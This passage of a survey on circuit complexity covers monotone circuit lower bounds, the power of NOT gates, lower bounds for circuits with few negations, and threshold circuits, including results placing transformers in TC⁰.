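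The general case works the same way. If ℓ is at most √k, a set of ℓ vertices contains two of the same colour with probability at most 1/2. Therefore, given that the core is a clique, each of the p sets is not a clique with probability at most 1/2. These events are independent because the petals are disjoint, so the probability that none of the p sets is a clique is at most 2^(−p).

| step | errors on small cliques | errors on multipartite graphs |
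|---|---|---|
| put two lists together | none | none |
| replace S and T with S ∪ T | none | none |
| delete a set of more than ℓ vertices | at most (k/n)^ℓ | none |
| replace p sets with their core | none | at most 2^(−p) |

Paul Erdős and Richard Rado proved in 1960 that any list of more than ℓ!(p − 1)^ℓ sets, each with at most ℓ elements, contains a sunflower with p petals. We pick disjoint sets from the list until no more can be added. If there are at least p of them, any p form a sunflower with an empty core. If there are fewer, they have at most (p − 1)ℓ elements between them, and every other set on the list contains at least one of these elements. Some element therefore lies in more than (ℓ − 1)!(p − 1)^(ℓ−1) of the sets. We put this element in the core, remove it from those sets, and repeat the argument on them, since each now has at most ℓ − 1 elements.

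So M can be ℓ!(p − 1)^ℓ. Each gate causes at most M² deletions and M² replacements, so it adds wrong rejections on at most a fraction M²(k/n)^ℓ of the small cliques and wrong acceptances on at most a fraction M²·2^(−p) of the multipartite graphs. With ℓ = √k, p = 10√k log₂ n and k at most n^(1/4), both fractions are below n^(−c√k) for some constant c > 0 once n is large.

The approximator at the output, however, makes large errors. If its list is empty, it rejects every small clique. Otherwise, the list contains a set of at most √k vertices. In at least half of the multipartite graphs, these vertices all have different colours, so the approximator wrongly accepts those graphs. Each gate contributes an error of only n^(−c√k), so the total can reach 1/2 only if the circuit has at least about n^(c√k) gates. For k = n^(1/4), that is more than 2^(c·n^(1/8)) gates.

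This argument fails for circuits with NOT gates. A single NOT gate applied to one edge variable outputs 1 exactly when that edge is missing. With n = 1,000 and k = 11, the edge is missing from more than 99.9% of the small cliques, where the correct output is 1, and present in about 90% of the multipartite graphs, where the correct output is 0. The gate doesn't detect cliques, but it gives the correct output on most test graphs of both kinds, so these tests alone can't rule out small circuits with NOT gates.

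### Alon and Boppana, and Tardos's function

Andreev soon proved an exponential bound for a different function, and Berg and Ulfberg (1999) say he used Razborov's technique. In 1987 Noga Alon and Ravi Boppana proved the first exponential bound for clique. They replaced sunflowers with a slightly looser structure, in which any two sets may overlap only within the core but a set need not contain all of it. This extended the bound of n^(c√k) to cliques of almost n^(2/3) vertices, where it is about 2^(n^(1/3)), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.

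For cliques of constant size k, Alon and Boppana's lower bound is close to the best possible. *The monotone complexity of k clique on random graphs* gives the bound as about n^k/(log n)^k gates, and trying every set of k vertices takes about n^k. Alon and Boppana also showed that small monotone circuits can't approximate the size of the largest clique. For example, monotone circuits need exponential size to distinguish graphs with a clique of n^0.8 vertices from graphs with no clique of n^0.2 vertices.

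Tardos noticed that the proof relies only on clique's outputs on the test graphs, so the same lower bound holds for any monotone function that shares those outputs. She looked for one that is easy to compute with negation.

The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its vertices so that every edge joins two different colours. It is never less than the size of the largest clique, since all the vertices of a clique need different colours. Both numbers are NP-hard to compute. The Lovász number of the graph's complement, which has an edge exactly where the original has none, lies between them and can be approximated in polynomial time by solving a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices. For a cycle of five vertices, the largest clique has size 2, the chromatic number is 3, and the Lovász number of the complement is √5, about 2.24. Rounding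 the approximation directly could make the result drop when an edge is added, so Tardos first added a small amount for every edge and then rounded.

Tardos's function outputs 1 if the result is at least k. On a small clique, the clique size and the chromatic number are both k, so the result, which lies between them, is also k and the function outputs 1. On a complete multipartite graph, both are at most k − 1, so it outputs 0. Alon and Boppana's bound therefore applies unchanged. The function is monotone and has polynomial-size circuits with NOT gates, but it needs exponential size without them.

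Tardos's function has also served as a check on claimed proofs that P and NP differ. In 2017 Norbert Blum posted one that extended the approximation method to circuits with NOT gates. His argument would also have implied that Tardos's function is not in P, but the function is in P, so the argument had to be wrong.

### Larger bounds for simpler functions

For matching, Razborov's n^(c log n) remained the best lower bound on monotone circuit size for forty years. In 1992, Ran Raz and Avi Wigderson showed that monotone circuits for matching need depth proportional to n, whereas randomised circuits with NOT gates can solve it in depth that is a power of log n. But depth does not determine size. The best known monotone circuits for matching have exponential size, and as late as November 2024, *Truly Supercritical Trade-offs for Resolution, Cutting Planes, Monotone Circuits, and Weisfeiler-Leman*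 raised the possibility that circuits of size n^(O(log n)) might exist.

The breakthrough came from relaxing the definition of a sunflower. Disjoint petals make errors easy to count, but the proof only needs at least one of the sets to be almost certainly present when the core is present. Benjamin Rossman introduced families with this property, now called robust sunflowers. In 2019 Alweiss, Lovett, Wu and Zhang proved that far shorter lists of sets are guaranteed to contain a robust sunflower, so the approximators can be shorter and the errors smaller.

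In *Monotone Circuit Complexity of Matching* (2025), Cavalar, Göös and colleagues used this result to prove that bipartite matching needs monotone circuits of size about 2^(n^(1/3)). Their positive test graphs, again the sparse ones, each consist of a single perfect matching. For the negative ones, they divide the vertices into two groups of odd size and include every edge between workers and jobs in the same group. A group of odd size can't be paired off completely, so there is no perfect matching, even though about half of all possible edges are present.

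The approximators are now ORs of small matchings, but sunflower lemmas apply to sets of vertices, and two different matchings may use the same vertices. Cavalar and colleagues solve this by randomly dividing the vertices into ℓ blocks and keeping only the matchings with exactly one edge within each block. Enough matchings remain, and each is determined by its vertices, so the lemma for sets applies.

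The same test graphs give a bound for an even simpler function, which is 1 if every connected component of a graph has an even number of vertices. The function is monotone because adding an edge can only merge components, and merging two even components produces another even one. An algorithm can compute it using memory proportional to log n. Cavalar and colleagues also added many inputs that the function ignores, and so obtained monotone functions that polynomial-size circuits of constant depth can compute with NOT gates but polynomial-size monotone circuits of any depth cannot. This settled a question that Michelangelo Grigni and Sipser asked in 1992.

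Rao (2026), in *Monotone circuit lower bounds from spread matchings*, raised the lower bound for matching to 2^(c√n). The bound holds even for circuits that only have to distinguish graphs with a perfect matching from graphs whose largest matching is less than half that size. Monotone circuits smaller than this therefore can't estimate, even to within a factor of two, how many workers can be matched to jobs.

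For functions in P, the largest exponents come from elsewhere. De Rezende and Vinyals, in *Lifting with Colourful Sunflowers*, reached about 2^(N^(1/3)) in 2025, where N is the number of input bits. In December 2025 Cavalar, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Negations are powerful even in small depth*, proved the same bound, 2^(N^(1/3−o(1))), for a function in the class NC², which means that polynomial-size circuits of depth proportional to (log N)² can compute it with NOT gates. (The o(1) stands for a quantity that goes to 0 as N grows.)

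The function is defined by a fixed matrix of zeros and ones with r rows and N columns. Each input bit selects or omits one column, and the output is 1 if the selected columns have rank r, with arithmetic modulo 2. Selecting more columns can't lower the rank, so the function is monotone. The positive test inputs select only about r columns, with r around N^(2/3). Each negative test input selects all the columns orthogonal to a random nonzero vector. These are about half of the columns, but they lie in a smaller subspace, so their rank is less than r. For a million columns, the positive test inputs select about 10,000 columns and the negative ones about 500,000.

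The bounds are easier to compare when they are all written in terms of N, the number of input bits. A bipartite graph with n vertices on each side takes N = n² bits, so an exponent of √n becomes N^(1/4). The table leaves out constants and lower-order terms.

| function | with NOT gates | gates needed without NOT |
|---|---|---|
| Tardos's function | polynomial size | 2^(N^(1/6)) |
| bipartite matching | polynomial size | 2^(N^(1/4)) |
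| function of de Rezende and Vinyals | polynomial size | 2^(N^(1/3)) |
| full rank modulo 2 | polynomial size, depth (log N)² | 2^(N^(1/3)) |
| clique | no polynomial-size circuits known | 2^(N^(1/4)) |
| Harnik–Raz function | no polynomial-size circuits known | 2^(N^(1/2)) |

Błasiok and Meierhöfer proved the bound for clique. Cavalar, Kumar and Rossman proved the one for the Harnik–Raz function, which is the largest proved for any explicitly defined function in NP. Most monotone functions need 2^(cN) gates, but nobody has proved this for a particular one. All these results describe growth as N increases, and because of their constants they give no useful number of gates for a given N.

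### Subtraction in arithmetic circuits

The gap is widest, and easiest to understand, for circuits that compute polynomials. An arithmetic circuit has gates for addition and multiplication instead of OR and AND. The monotone version has no subtraction and no negative constants, but it can still compute any polynomial with non-negative coefficients.

Leslie Valiant proved the first exponential gap in *Negation can be exponentially powerful* (1980), five years before Razborov's bounds. His polynomial has one term for each perfect matching of a planar graph (one that can be drawn without crossing edges). A determinant computes it efficiently, but monotone circuits for polynomials of this kind need size at least 2^(c√n), where n is the number of variables.

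A single subtraction is enough to close the gap. To remove all the others from a circuit, represent every intermediate value as a difference a − b and compute a and b separately. Sums and products of such values need no subtraction:

(a − b) + (c − d) = (a + c) − (b + d)

(a − b)(c − d) = (ac + bd) − (ad + bc)

An arithmetic circuit can be rewritten to use only one subtraction, at the end, and it grows by a factor of at most six. Boolean circuits cannot always be reduced to one NOT gate, since by Markov's theorem many functions need more.

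Cavalar, Fabris and colleagues found a polynomial for which the gap is as large as possible. It is based on a graph with n/2 vertices, where each vertex i has two variables, yᵢ for "selected" and zᵢ for "left out". Each selection of vertices corresponds to one product. With three vertices, selecting 1 and 3 gives y₁z₂y₃. The polynomial P is the sum of all 2^(n/2) products, each with the coefficient (e − 1)², where e is the number of edges with both ends selected. The coefficient is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when e = 1.

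Since (e − 1)² = e² − 2e + 1, the polynomial splits into three parts:

P = Q₂ − 2Q₁ + Q₀.

Q₀ contains every product once and factorises as (y₁ + z₁)(y₂ + z₂)(y₃ + z₃)…, which takes only about n gates. Q₁ contains each product e times. For an edge between vertices u and v, replacing the factors for u and v in Q₀ with y_u and y_v leaves exactly the selections that include both vertices. Summing the results over all edges gives Q₁. Q₂ contains each product e² times and comes from pairs of edges in the same way.

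| edges selected (e) | from Q₂ | from −2Q₁ | from Q₀ | coefficient in P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | −4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | −6 | 1 | 4 |

The circuit first generates all the products, including the unwanted ones with e = 1, because this takes few gates. It then cancels the unwanted ones by subtraction. For a graph with two vertices and an edge between them, Q₀ is y₁y₂ + y₁z₂ + z₁y₂ + z₁z₂, and Q₁ and Q₂ are both y₁y₂. The subtraction leaves y₁z₂ + z₁y₂ + z₁z₂. If each vertex has a bounded number of edges, the circuit is a sum of products of sums, with size O(n³) and depth three.

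A monotone circuit cannot remove a product that contributes to its output, so it must never generate one for a selection with e = 1. If the circuit has s gates, then by a standard lemma P is a sum of at most s terms g·h, where g and h concern different vertices and each covers at least about a third of them. Multiplying g by h combines every selection in g with every selection in h, and none of these combinations may contain exactly one edge. Cavalar, Fabris and colleagues use an expander, a graph in which any such division of the vertices cuts many edges. This creates many ways for a combination to contain exactly one edge, and a single term g·h can cover only an exponentially small share of a suitable set of products. So s is at least 2^(cn). Since P has at most 2^(n/2) products, a circuit that adds them all up is not much larger than that, and the gap could be wider only in the constant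 c.

Subtracting two large and nearly equal numbers magnifies their rounding errors, so algorithms without subtraction are numerically more stable. In *Derandomized Sunflowers and Radical Lower Bounds*, Cavalar, Fabris and colleagues (2026) construct a polynomial with small circuits such that every power of it needs monotone circuits of exponential size. Computing a power of a polynomial with a monotone circuit and then taking a root is therefore not always an efficient way to avoid subtraction.

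The proof uses a lower bound for monotone Boolean circuits. Replacing each addition with OR and each multiplication with AND turns a monotone arithmetic circuit for P into a monotone Boolean circuit that tests whether P is positive. A power of P is positive exactly when P is, so the same Boolean lower bound applies to every power of P. There is no such conversion from Boolean to arithmetic circuits, so an arithmetic lower bound does not imply a Boolean one.

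### Where the gap is known and where it is not

The functions with a proven exponential gap have fast algorithms that either let contributions cancel or track a parity that flips back and forth as inputs are added. Efficient algorithms for matching, full rank, and deciding whether a system of linear equations modulo 2 is contradictory use determinants or elimination. Tardos's function requires numerical optimisation over matrices. The function about connected components can be computed by counting vertices modulo 2.

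Many monotone functions show no such gap. AND, OR and majority have small monotone circuits, and for slice functions, as shown earlier, removing the NOT gates adds little to the circuit size. Valiant's lower bound applies to the polynomial that lists the perfect matchings of a planar graph. It is still unknown whether deciding if a planar graph has a perfect matching is hard for monotone Boolean circuits. No one knows of a monotone function that needs monotone circuits of exponential size but can be computed efficiently by circuits with NOT gates whose depth is constant, or even proportional to log N. The constant-depth functions from 2025 need monotone circuits of more than polynomial size, but the proven bound is well below exponential.

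For clique, negation helps at least a little. A graph contains a triangle if two vertices joined by an edge also have a common neighbour, and multiplying the graph's table of edges by itself finds all pairs with a common neighbour. Fischer and Meyer's method for matrix products does this with slightly more than n^2.81 gates, while Alon and Boppana proved that monotone circuits need at least about n³/(log n)³. For large cliques, the gap between circuits with and without NOT gates is exponential if P equals NP, because clique then has polynomial-size circuits with NOT gates. The gap may be small if clique needs exponential size even with NOT gates.

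## Lower bounds for circuits with a few NOT gates, 2005 to 2026

A large enough circuit can compute clique without NOT gates, but a polynomial-size circuit cannot. Nobody knows whether a polynomial-size circuit can compute clique with unlimited NOT gates. Researchers have made progress on how many NOT gates such a circuit must contain, if one exists.

A graph on n vertices has N = n(n − 1)/2 possible edges, so the circuit has N input bits. Fischer's conversion turns any polynomial-size circuit for clique into another polynomial-size circuit with at most ⌈log₂(N + 1)⌉ NOT gates, which is about 2 log₂ n, or 19 for a thousand vertices. A proof that clique circuits with this many NOT gates need superpolynomial size, meaning more gates than any fixed power of n, would therefore show that clique has no polynomial-size circuits and that P differs from NP. Koroth and Sarma (2017), in *Depth Lower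 Bounds against Circuits with Sparse Orientation*, call this point a "chasm".

### Cutting a circuit at its NOT gates

Razborov's test graphs can't prove lower bounds for circuits with even one NOT gate, because the graphs that contain a clique have far fewer edges than the graphs that don't. Rossman explains in *Correlation Bounds Against Monotone NC1* (2014) that a circuit can count the edges and use its NOT gate to accept only the sparse graphs, which classifies every test graph correctly.

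Amano and Maruoka got around this by comparing graphs that differ in a single edge (*A superpolynomial lower bound for a circuit computing the clique function*, 1998; journal version 2005). The boundary of a monotone function f is the set of pairs (x, y) where y is x with one 0 changed to 1, f(x) = 0 and f(y) = 1. They proved that if a circuit with t NOT gates computes f, then there are 2ᵗ⁺¹ − 1 monotone functions whose boundaries together contain the boundary of f, and each of these functions has a monotone circuit no larger than the original circuit.

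To see why, we number the NOT gates so that each comes after any that feed into it. If we fix the outputs of the first i − 1 NOT gates to constants, the input to the i-th is a monotone function, since only AND and OR gates remain before it. The constants can be chosen in 2ⁱ⁻¹ ways, so this NOT gate contributes 2ⁱ⁻¹ monotone functions. The circuit's output contributes another 2ᵗ, one for each way of fixing all t NOT gates. The total is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵗ = 2ᵗ⁺¹ − 1.

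Let (x, y) be any pair on the boundary of f. If no NOT gate changes its output between x and y, fixing every NOT gate at its current value gives a monotone function that agrees with f on both inputs, so it rises from 0 to 1. Otherwise, take the first NOT gate that changes. The earlier NOT gates stay constant, so the input to this gate is one of the listed functions, and that function must also rise from 0 to 1.

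The carry bit of a binary adder is a small example. Written with one NOT gate, it is

(x AND y) OR (z AND (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)).

The input to the NOT gate is x AND y. Fixing the NOT gate at 0 also turns the circuit into x AND y, and fixing it at 1 turns it into the majority of x, y and z, so two of the three functions are identical. If y is already 1 and x switches on, the carry rises and the NOT gate changes, so x AND y covers the pair. If z switches on instead, the NOT gate stays at 1 and the majority covers the pair.

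When t is small, at least one of these few monotone functions has to cover a large share of the boundary. Amano and Maruoka showed that small monotone circuits cannot do this for clique, using test graphs of many sizes and applying the pigeonhole principle repeatedly. They proved that circuits that detect cliques of (log n)^(3√(log n)) vertices with at most (1/6) log log n NOT gates need at least 2^((1/5)(log n)^√(log n)) gates. This lower bound is huge, but it applies only to circuits with very few NOT gates, since (1/6) log log n reaches 1 when n is 2⁶⁴ and 2 when n is 2⁴⁰⁹⁶.

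### Rossman's bound for shallow circuits

Rossman allowed far more NOT gates but restricted the depth. His result is about NC¹, the class of polynomial-size circuits whose depth is proportional to log n, where n is now the number of input bits. For every ε > 0, he constructed a monotone function that NC¹ circuits with (1/2 − ε) log n NOT gates cannot compute. These circuits do hardly better than guessing, giving the right output on only slightly more than half of all inputs.

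He first proved that shallow monotone circuits are bad at deciding whether a random graph contains a cycle of a certain length, and from this problem he built a function that is about equally hard on uniformly random inputs. Then he showed how much NOT gates can help. Suppose a monotone function is 1 on exactly half of all inputs, and monotone circuits of some size and depth compute it correctly on at most a fraction 1/2 + δ of them. Circuits of the same size and depth with t NOT gates are then correct on at most

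1/2 + (2ᵗ⁺¹ − 1)δ.

Each extra NOT gate roughly doubles the possible advantage over guessing. For Rossman's function, δ is close to 1/√n, so the advantage stays negligible until t, the number of NOT gates, is near (1/2) log n. The method cannot go much further, because δ is never much smaller than 1/√n. Every monotone function agrees with a constant, a single variable or the majority function on at least a fraction 1/2 + c(log n)/√n of inputs, for some constant c > 0, and all of these have shallow monotone circuits.

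Rossman calls the bound "half optimal" because NC¹ circuits with ⌈log(n + 1)⌉ NOT gates can compute every function in NC¹. His function has polynomial-size monotone circuits of greater depth, so the bound limits only shallow circuits and does not bear directly on P versus NP.

### Andrades's bound for clique

In November 2026 the allowance for clique itself rose from log log n to a constant times log n, with no restriction on depth. Andrades (2026), in *Circuit Complexity of Clique with a Logarithmic Negation Budget*, proved that any polynomial-size circuit that detects cliques of n/2 vertices needs at least

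(1/2) log n − log log n − O(1)

NOT gates. He kept the boundary covering and replaced the repeated pigeonhole argument.

Let k = n/2, rounded down. Choose L of the n vertices, divide them into k − 1 classes of nearly equal size, and put an edge between every two vertices in different classes. This Turán graph has no clique of size k. Adding one edge inside a class creates such a clique, made up of the two ends of the edge and one vertex from each of the other classes. The two graphs are therefore a boundary pair, and one of the 2ᵗ⁺¹ − 1 monotone functions has to cover it.

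Let g be one of these functions, and let L₀ < L₁ < … < Lₘ be a sequence of sizes. Let pᵢ be the probability that g accepts a random clique on Lᵢ vertices, and qᵢ the probability that it accepts a random Turán graph on Lᵢ vertices. The clique on the same vertices contains the Turán graph with its extra edge, so g accepts the clique whenever it accepts that graph. The probability that g covers a random pair of size Lᵢ is therefore at most pᵢ − qᵢ.

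Suppose small monotone circuits can barely distinguish a clique on Lᵢ vertices from a Turán graph on the next larger size, so that pᵢ is at most qᵢ₊₁ + 1/m. Then

pᵢ − qᵢ ≤ (qᵢ₊₁ − qᵢ) + 1/m.

When we add this up for i = 0 to m − 1, the intermediate q's cancel, leaving at most (qₘ − q₀) + 1. This is at most 2, because the probability of accepting a Turán graph can rise by at most 1 in total. On average over the m sizes, g therefore covers at most a fraction 2/m of the pairs, so it cannot detect the extra edge well at many sizes. Covering all the pairs takes at least m/2 functions, so t must be at least log m − O(1).

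The remaining step is to find how many sizes fit between 3n/4 and n, using matchings. If L is between k and 2(k − 1), the Turán graph's k − 1 classes contain one or two vertices each, so its only missing edges are those inside the classes of two, and they form a matching. In a clique on L − d of the L vertices, every missing edge touches one of the d vertices left out, so at most d of the missing edges can form a matching. For example, with L = 6 and k = 5, a Turán graph with classes {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5} and {6} lacks the edges 12 and 34, which form a matching. A clique on vertices 1 to 5 lacks only the edges at vertex 6, no two of which form a matching.

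Swapping AND and OR throughout a monotone circuit gives a circuit that distinguishes graphs by their missing edges. A small monotone circuit that distinguished Turán graphs from slightly smaller cliques would therefore yield one that distinguishes bipartite graphs with a perfect matching from graphs whose largest matching has at most d edges. A circuit with only a slight advantage is enough, because Andrades runs it on many random relabellings of the vertices and takes a vote, which a small monotone circuit can count.

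By Rao's bound, this matching task needs at least 2^(cd/√n) gates, which exceeds a given power of n once d is a large enough multiple of √n log n. About √n/log n sizes spaced that far apart fit between 3n/4 and n, and the logarithm of that number is (1/2) log n − log log n.

### Larger constants, and why they are not enough

Andrades reports two stronger bounds. Kardeş independently proved a bound of (1 − o(1)) log n, and a language model proved one of (2 − o(1)) log n. Andrades had used a language model only for literature searches while finding his own proof. He then asked a model to improve the result without showing it the proof, and it also reached (1 − o(1)) log n. Given both proofs, it combined their ideas to prove the larger bound. Andrades plans to publish an exposition.

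| result | number of NOT gates | leading term at n = 2⁶⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Amano and Maruoka | (1/6) log log n | 1 |
| Andrades | (1/2) log n − log log n − O(1) | 32 |
| Kardeş | (1 − o(1)) log n | 64 |
| language model | (2 − o(1)) log n | 128 |
| needed for P ≠ NP | ⌈log(N + 1)⌉ | 127 |

The 128 in the table is larger than 127, but the o(1) in the bound stands for smaller terms that are subtracted. A bound can prove that P differs from NP only if it holds for circuits with ⌈log(N + 1)⌉ NOT gates. A bound that falls short of this number by even a small multiple of log log n is not enough, because some functions in P also need superpolynomial size with that few NOT gates.

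Koroth and Sarma credit Jukna with such a bound for circuits with log n − 16 log log n NOT gates, for functions with n input bits and several outputs. For a simple example, take 2ᵗ separate bipartite graphs and ask whether each has a perfect matching. Suppose a circuit with t NOT gates computes all the answers, and pick a NOT gate with no other NOT gate before it. Set every edge variable to 1 in the first half of the graphs and to 0 in the second half. If the input to the NOT gate is then 1, keep the first half fixed at 1. Because the input is monotone, it stays 1 whatever the second half contains. If the input is 0, keep the second half fixed at 0, and the input stays 0 whatever the first half contains. Either way, the NOT gate becomes a constant and half of the graphs are still free to vary. Repeating this for t rounds leaves a monotone circuit that solves matching for one free graph.

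If each graph has (log n)⁵ input bits, then by Rao's bound the monotone circuit needs about 2^((log n)^(5/4)) gates, up to a constant in the exponent, which is more than any power of n. The n input bits hold n/(log n)⁵ graphs, so circuits with up to about log n − 5 log log n NOT gates need superpolynomial size. Matching is in P, so by Fischer's conversion ⌈log(n + 1)⌉ NOT gates, only about 5 log log n more, are enough for polynomial size.

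Building on Jukna's work, Kardeş showed that the same can happen for monotone functions with a single output. Andrades therefore thinks the lower-order terms are harder than the constant. P versus NP was still open in December 2026, when Lance Fortnow advised readers of *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) not to expect AI to settle it soon.

Counting NOT gates also ignores how much each one does. Koroth and Sarma instead count how many input variables a gate's function needs in negated form. This number is one for "x and not y" and two for x XOR y. They proved that if no gate in a circuit that detects cliques of n/2 vertices in an n-vertex graph needs more than w negated variables, then w times the circuit's depth is at least proportional to n. But a few gates that need many negated variables can greatly reduce depth. From a circuit for perfect matching,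 Koroth and Sarma derived a monotone function that monotone circuits cannot compute in depth polynomial in log n. A non-monotone circuit can compute it in such depth with only two internal gates that compute non-monotone functions.

### Learning and cryptography

NOT gates also make functions harder to learn. Blais and colleagues studied algorithms that see the outputs of an unknown function on random inputs and have to predict it with error at most ε. If some circuit with t NOT gates computes the function, however large that circuit is, they can learn it in time

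n^(O(2ᵗ√n/ε)).

The reason is that such functions are not very sensitive to their inputs. Sensitivity here is the number of input bits that would change the output if flipped individually, averaged over random inputs. For a monotone function this average is at most √n, which is 100 for 10,000 input bits, whereas for parity it is 10,000. A function computed with t NOT gates is the parity of at most about 2ᵗ monotone functions, or the negation of that parity, so its average is at most about 2ᵗ√n. A weighted sum of parities over fairly small sets of variables approximates a function with a low average well, and the algorithm estimates the weights from examples.

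Each extra NOT gate doubles the exponent in this running time, which squares the time. Blais and colleagues proved that this growth is nearly unavoidable. For t up to (1/28) log n and a wide range of ε, every learning algorithm must see the function's value on at least 2^(c·2ᵗ√n/ε) inputs, even if it chooses the inputs itself. With around (1/2) log n NOT gates, no algorithm can be expected to do much better than the 2ⁿ steps needed to read the function's whole table.

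Testing whether a function changes value only a few times can be easier than learning it. *Testing k-Monotonicity* (Canonne, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2016) gives a test that distinguishes functions whose value changes at most k times along any chain from functions that are far from having this property. For a fixed error, the test needs 2^(O(√n log n)) queries whatever k is, while the resources needed for learning grow exponentially with k√n.

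Cryptography needs functions that are hard to predict, so it needs many NOT gates. A pseudorandom function is easy to compute with a secret key, but without the key no efficient test can distinguish it from a random function. One test switches on the n input bits one at a time and counts how often the output drops from 1 to 0. The output of a random function drops at about a quarter of the steps, whereas the output of a circuit with t NOT gates drops at most 2ᵗ − 1 times. A pseudorandom function therefore needs at least about log n − 2 NOT gates, almost as many as any function can need.

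Circuits that encode messages with error-correcting codes need nearly as many NOT gates, for a different reason. Suppose that any two messages have codewords that differ in at least a tenth of their bits, and that the input bits switch on one at a time. At each step, if no output bit drops from 1 to 0, at least a tenth of the output bits must rise from 0 to 1. This can happen at most ten times in a row, so some output bit drops at least once in every eleven steps. With 1,000 input bits, this happens at least 90 times, which requires at least seven NOT gates. Ten are enough for any function of 1,000 bits.

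The test for pseudorandom functions requires choosing the inputs. Weak pseudorandom functions only have to withstand tests that use outputs on random inputs, and two random inputs almost never lie on the same chain. The learning algorithm of Blais and colleagues still works as a test for weak pseudorandom functions, because it can learn to predict a function computed with few NOT gates but not a random function. *New Distinguishers for Negation-Limited Weak Pseudorandom Functions* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives further tests for circuits with few NOT gates.

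## Threshold circuits with only positive weights, 1989 to 2015

The lower bounds so far concern circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, and most of them hold for any number of layers. A neural network usually has few layers, but each neuron can take a weighted sum of thousands of signals. The closest classical model is a threshold circuit of constant depth. A function is in the class TC⁰ if threshold circuits can compute it with a number of gates polynomial in the input length n and a number of layers that stays fixed as n grows. Such circuits can add, multiply and divide.

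This model also fits neurons with graded outputs fairly well. A sigmoid neuron's output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as its input grows. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) compares sigmoid networks with threshold circuits that have small weights. At the same depth, the two compute the same functions up to a polynomial factor in size, as long as the sigmoid network's weights are at most polynomial in n and its outputs for 0 and 1 are clearly separated. The polynomial factor can still matter, because three-layer sigmoid networks compute the parity of n bits with a number of connections proportional to n, which constant-depth threshold circuits cannot do.

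### Transformers in TC⁰

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that transformers with a fixed number of layers compute only functions in TC⁰ if, on an input of n tokens, they calculate with numbers of at most c log n bits for some constant c.

Each step of a transformer either applies a function to a few numbers or adds as many as n of them. A few numbers have O(log n) bits in total, so a lookup table for any function of them has only polynomially many rows, and a small circuit can implement it. Threshold circuits can also add n such numbers in constant depth a. A transformer with d layers can therefore be converted into a threshold circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2a)d.

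Later work strengthened the result. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) shows that one simple algorithm can generate the circuits for all input lengths. Strobl (2023), in *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits*, proves the same for an idealised form of attention that divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to far higher precision than any real model uses. These results cover a single pass through the network. A model that writes out intermediate steps runs the network again for every token, so the bound does not cover the whole run.

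Conversely, *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows that transformers with logarithmic precision can compute everything in TC⁰ if they receive polynomially many filler tokens. The filler positions stand for the gates of a threshold circuit and their inputs. Attention averages a gate's inputs, and the average shows whether enough of them are 1. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), what such transformers can compute depends mainly on their precision and depth, and hardly on their width or type of attention.

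### Each layer counts when weights are positive

Andrew Yao showed in 1989 that depth matters for threshold circuits with only positive weights. For each k, he found a function that AND and OR gates can compute in 2k layers, but that positive threshold circuits with k layers can compute only with exponential size. Håstad and Goldmann's *On the Power of Small-Depth Threshold Circuits* (1991) reduced the difference in depth to one layer and allowed positive weights of any size. Their function fₖ is a tree with k alternating layers of AND and OR gates and N^(2k−2) input variables. A positive threshold circuit with k − 1 layers needs at least 2^(cN) gates to compute it, for some constant c > 0.

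The smallest example is (x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₃ OR x₄), which a single threshold gate cannot compute even with negative weights. By the parallelogram constraint, a gate that fires when only x₁ and x₃ are on, and also when only x₂ and x₄ are on, must fire when only x₁ and x₂ are on or when only x₃ and x₄ are on, and the formula is false in both of those cases.

With more layers, the sign of the weights begins to matter. The proof uses two kinds of test inputs. Positive inputs make fₖ equal to 1 with as few ones as possible, and negative inputs make it equal to 0 with as many ones as possible. For example, f₂ with N = 100 has 10,000 variables in 100 groups and is 1 if every group contains a 1. Its positive test inputs have one 1 in each group, so 100 ones. Its negative test inputs have zeros throughout one group and ones everywhere else, so 9,900 ones.

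Håstad and Goldmann prove by induction that if a small positive circuit with k − 2 layers outputs 1 on more than a tiny share of the positive test inputs, it outputs 1 on at least as large a share of the negative ones, apart from a negligible error. In a circuit with k − 1 layers, the top gate takes a sum of the outputs of such circuits, with positive weights. On average, this sum is therefore at least about as high on the inputs the circuit should reject as on those it should accept.

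If a subcircuit is active mainly on inputs whose correct output is 0, a negative weight lets a gate count that activity as evidence against an output of 1. For f₂, as for Razborov's test graphs, one gate with negative weights can classify all the test inputs correctly by accepting those with few ones.

A theorem of Eric Allender implies that three layers are enough for every fₖ if negative weights are allowed, with circuits of size 2^((log n)^c), only slightly more than polynomial. Circuits with nine layers of positive gates still need exponential size to compute f₁₀.

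The hierarchy holds only if the circuits are not given negated inputs. If they were, De Morgan's laws would turn any threshold circuit into a positive one at most twice as large, and Håstad and Goldmann's lower bound would contradict Allender's theorem.

### What is known once negative weights are allowed

Theorists cannot prove anything comparable for threshold circuits with weights of either sign. Even for two layers, nobody has shown that some function in NP needs more than polynomially many gates.

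In 2016 Kane and Williams, in *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds*, proved the first bounds above linear. They showed that two-layer threshold circuits need about n^1.5 gates and n^2.5 wires to compute a certain function in P, and they also proved a bound of n^1.5 gates for three layers with small weights. In March 2026 Chen, Tal and Wang, in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, raised the two-layer bound to n^(2.5−ε) gates, for every ε > 0. Their function is in E^NP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time given instant answers to questions in NP. The proof uses Ryan Williams's method, which turns an algorithm that analyses circuits slightly faster than trying all inputs into a lower bound for those circuits. In August 2026 Nag, in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ∘ THR and THR ∘ THR*, proved that some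 function in E^NP needs nearly n³ wires.

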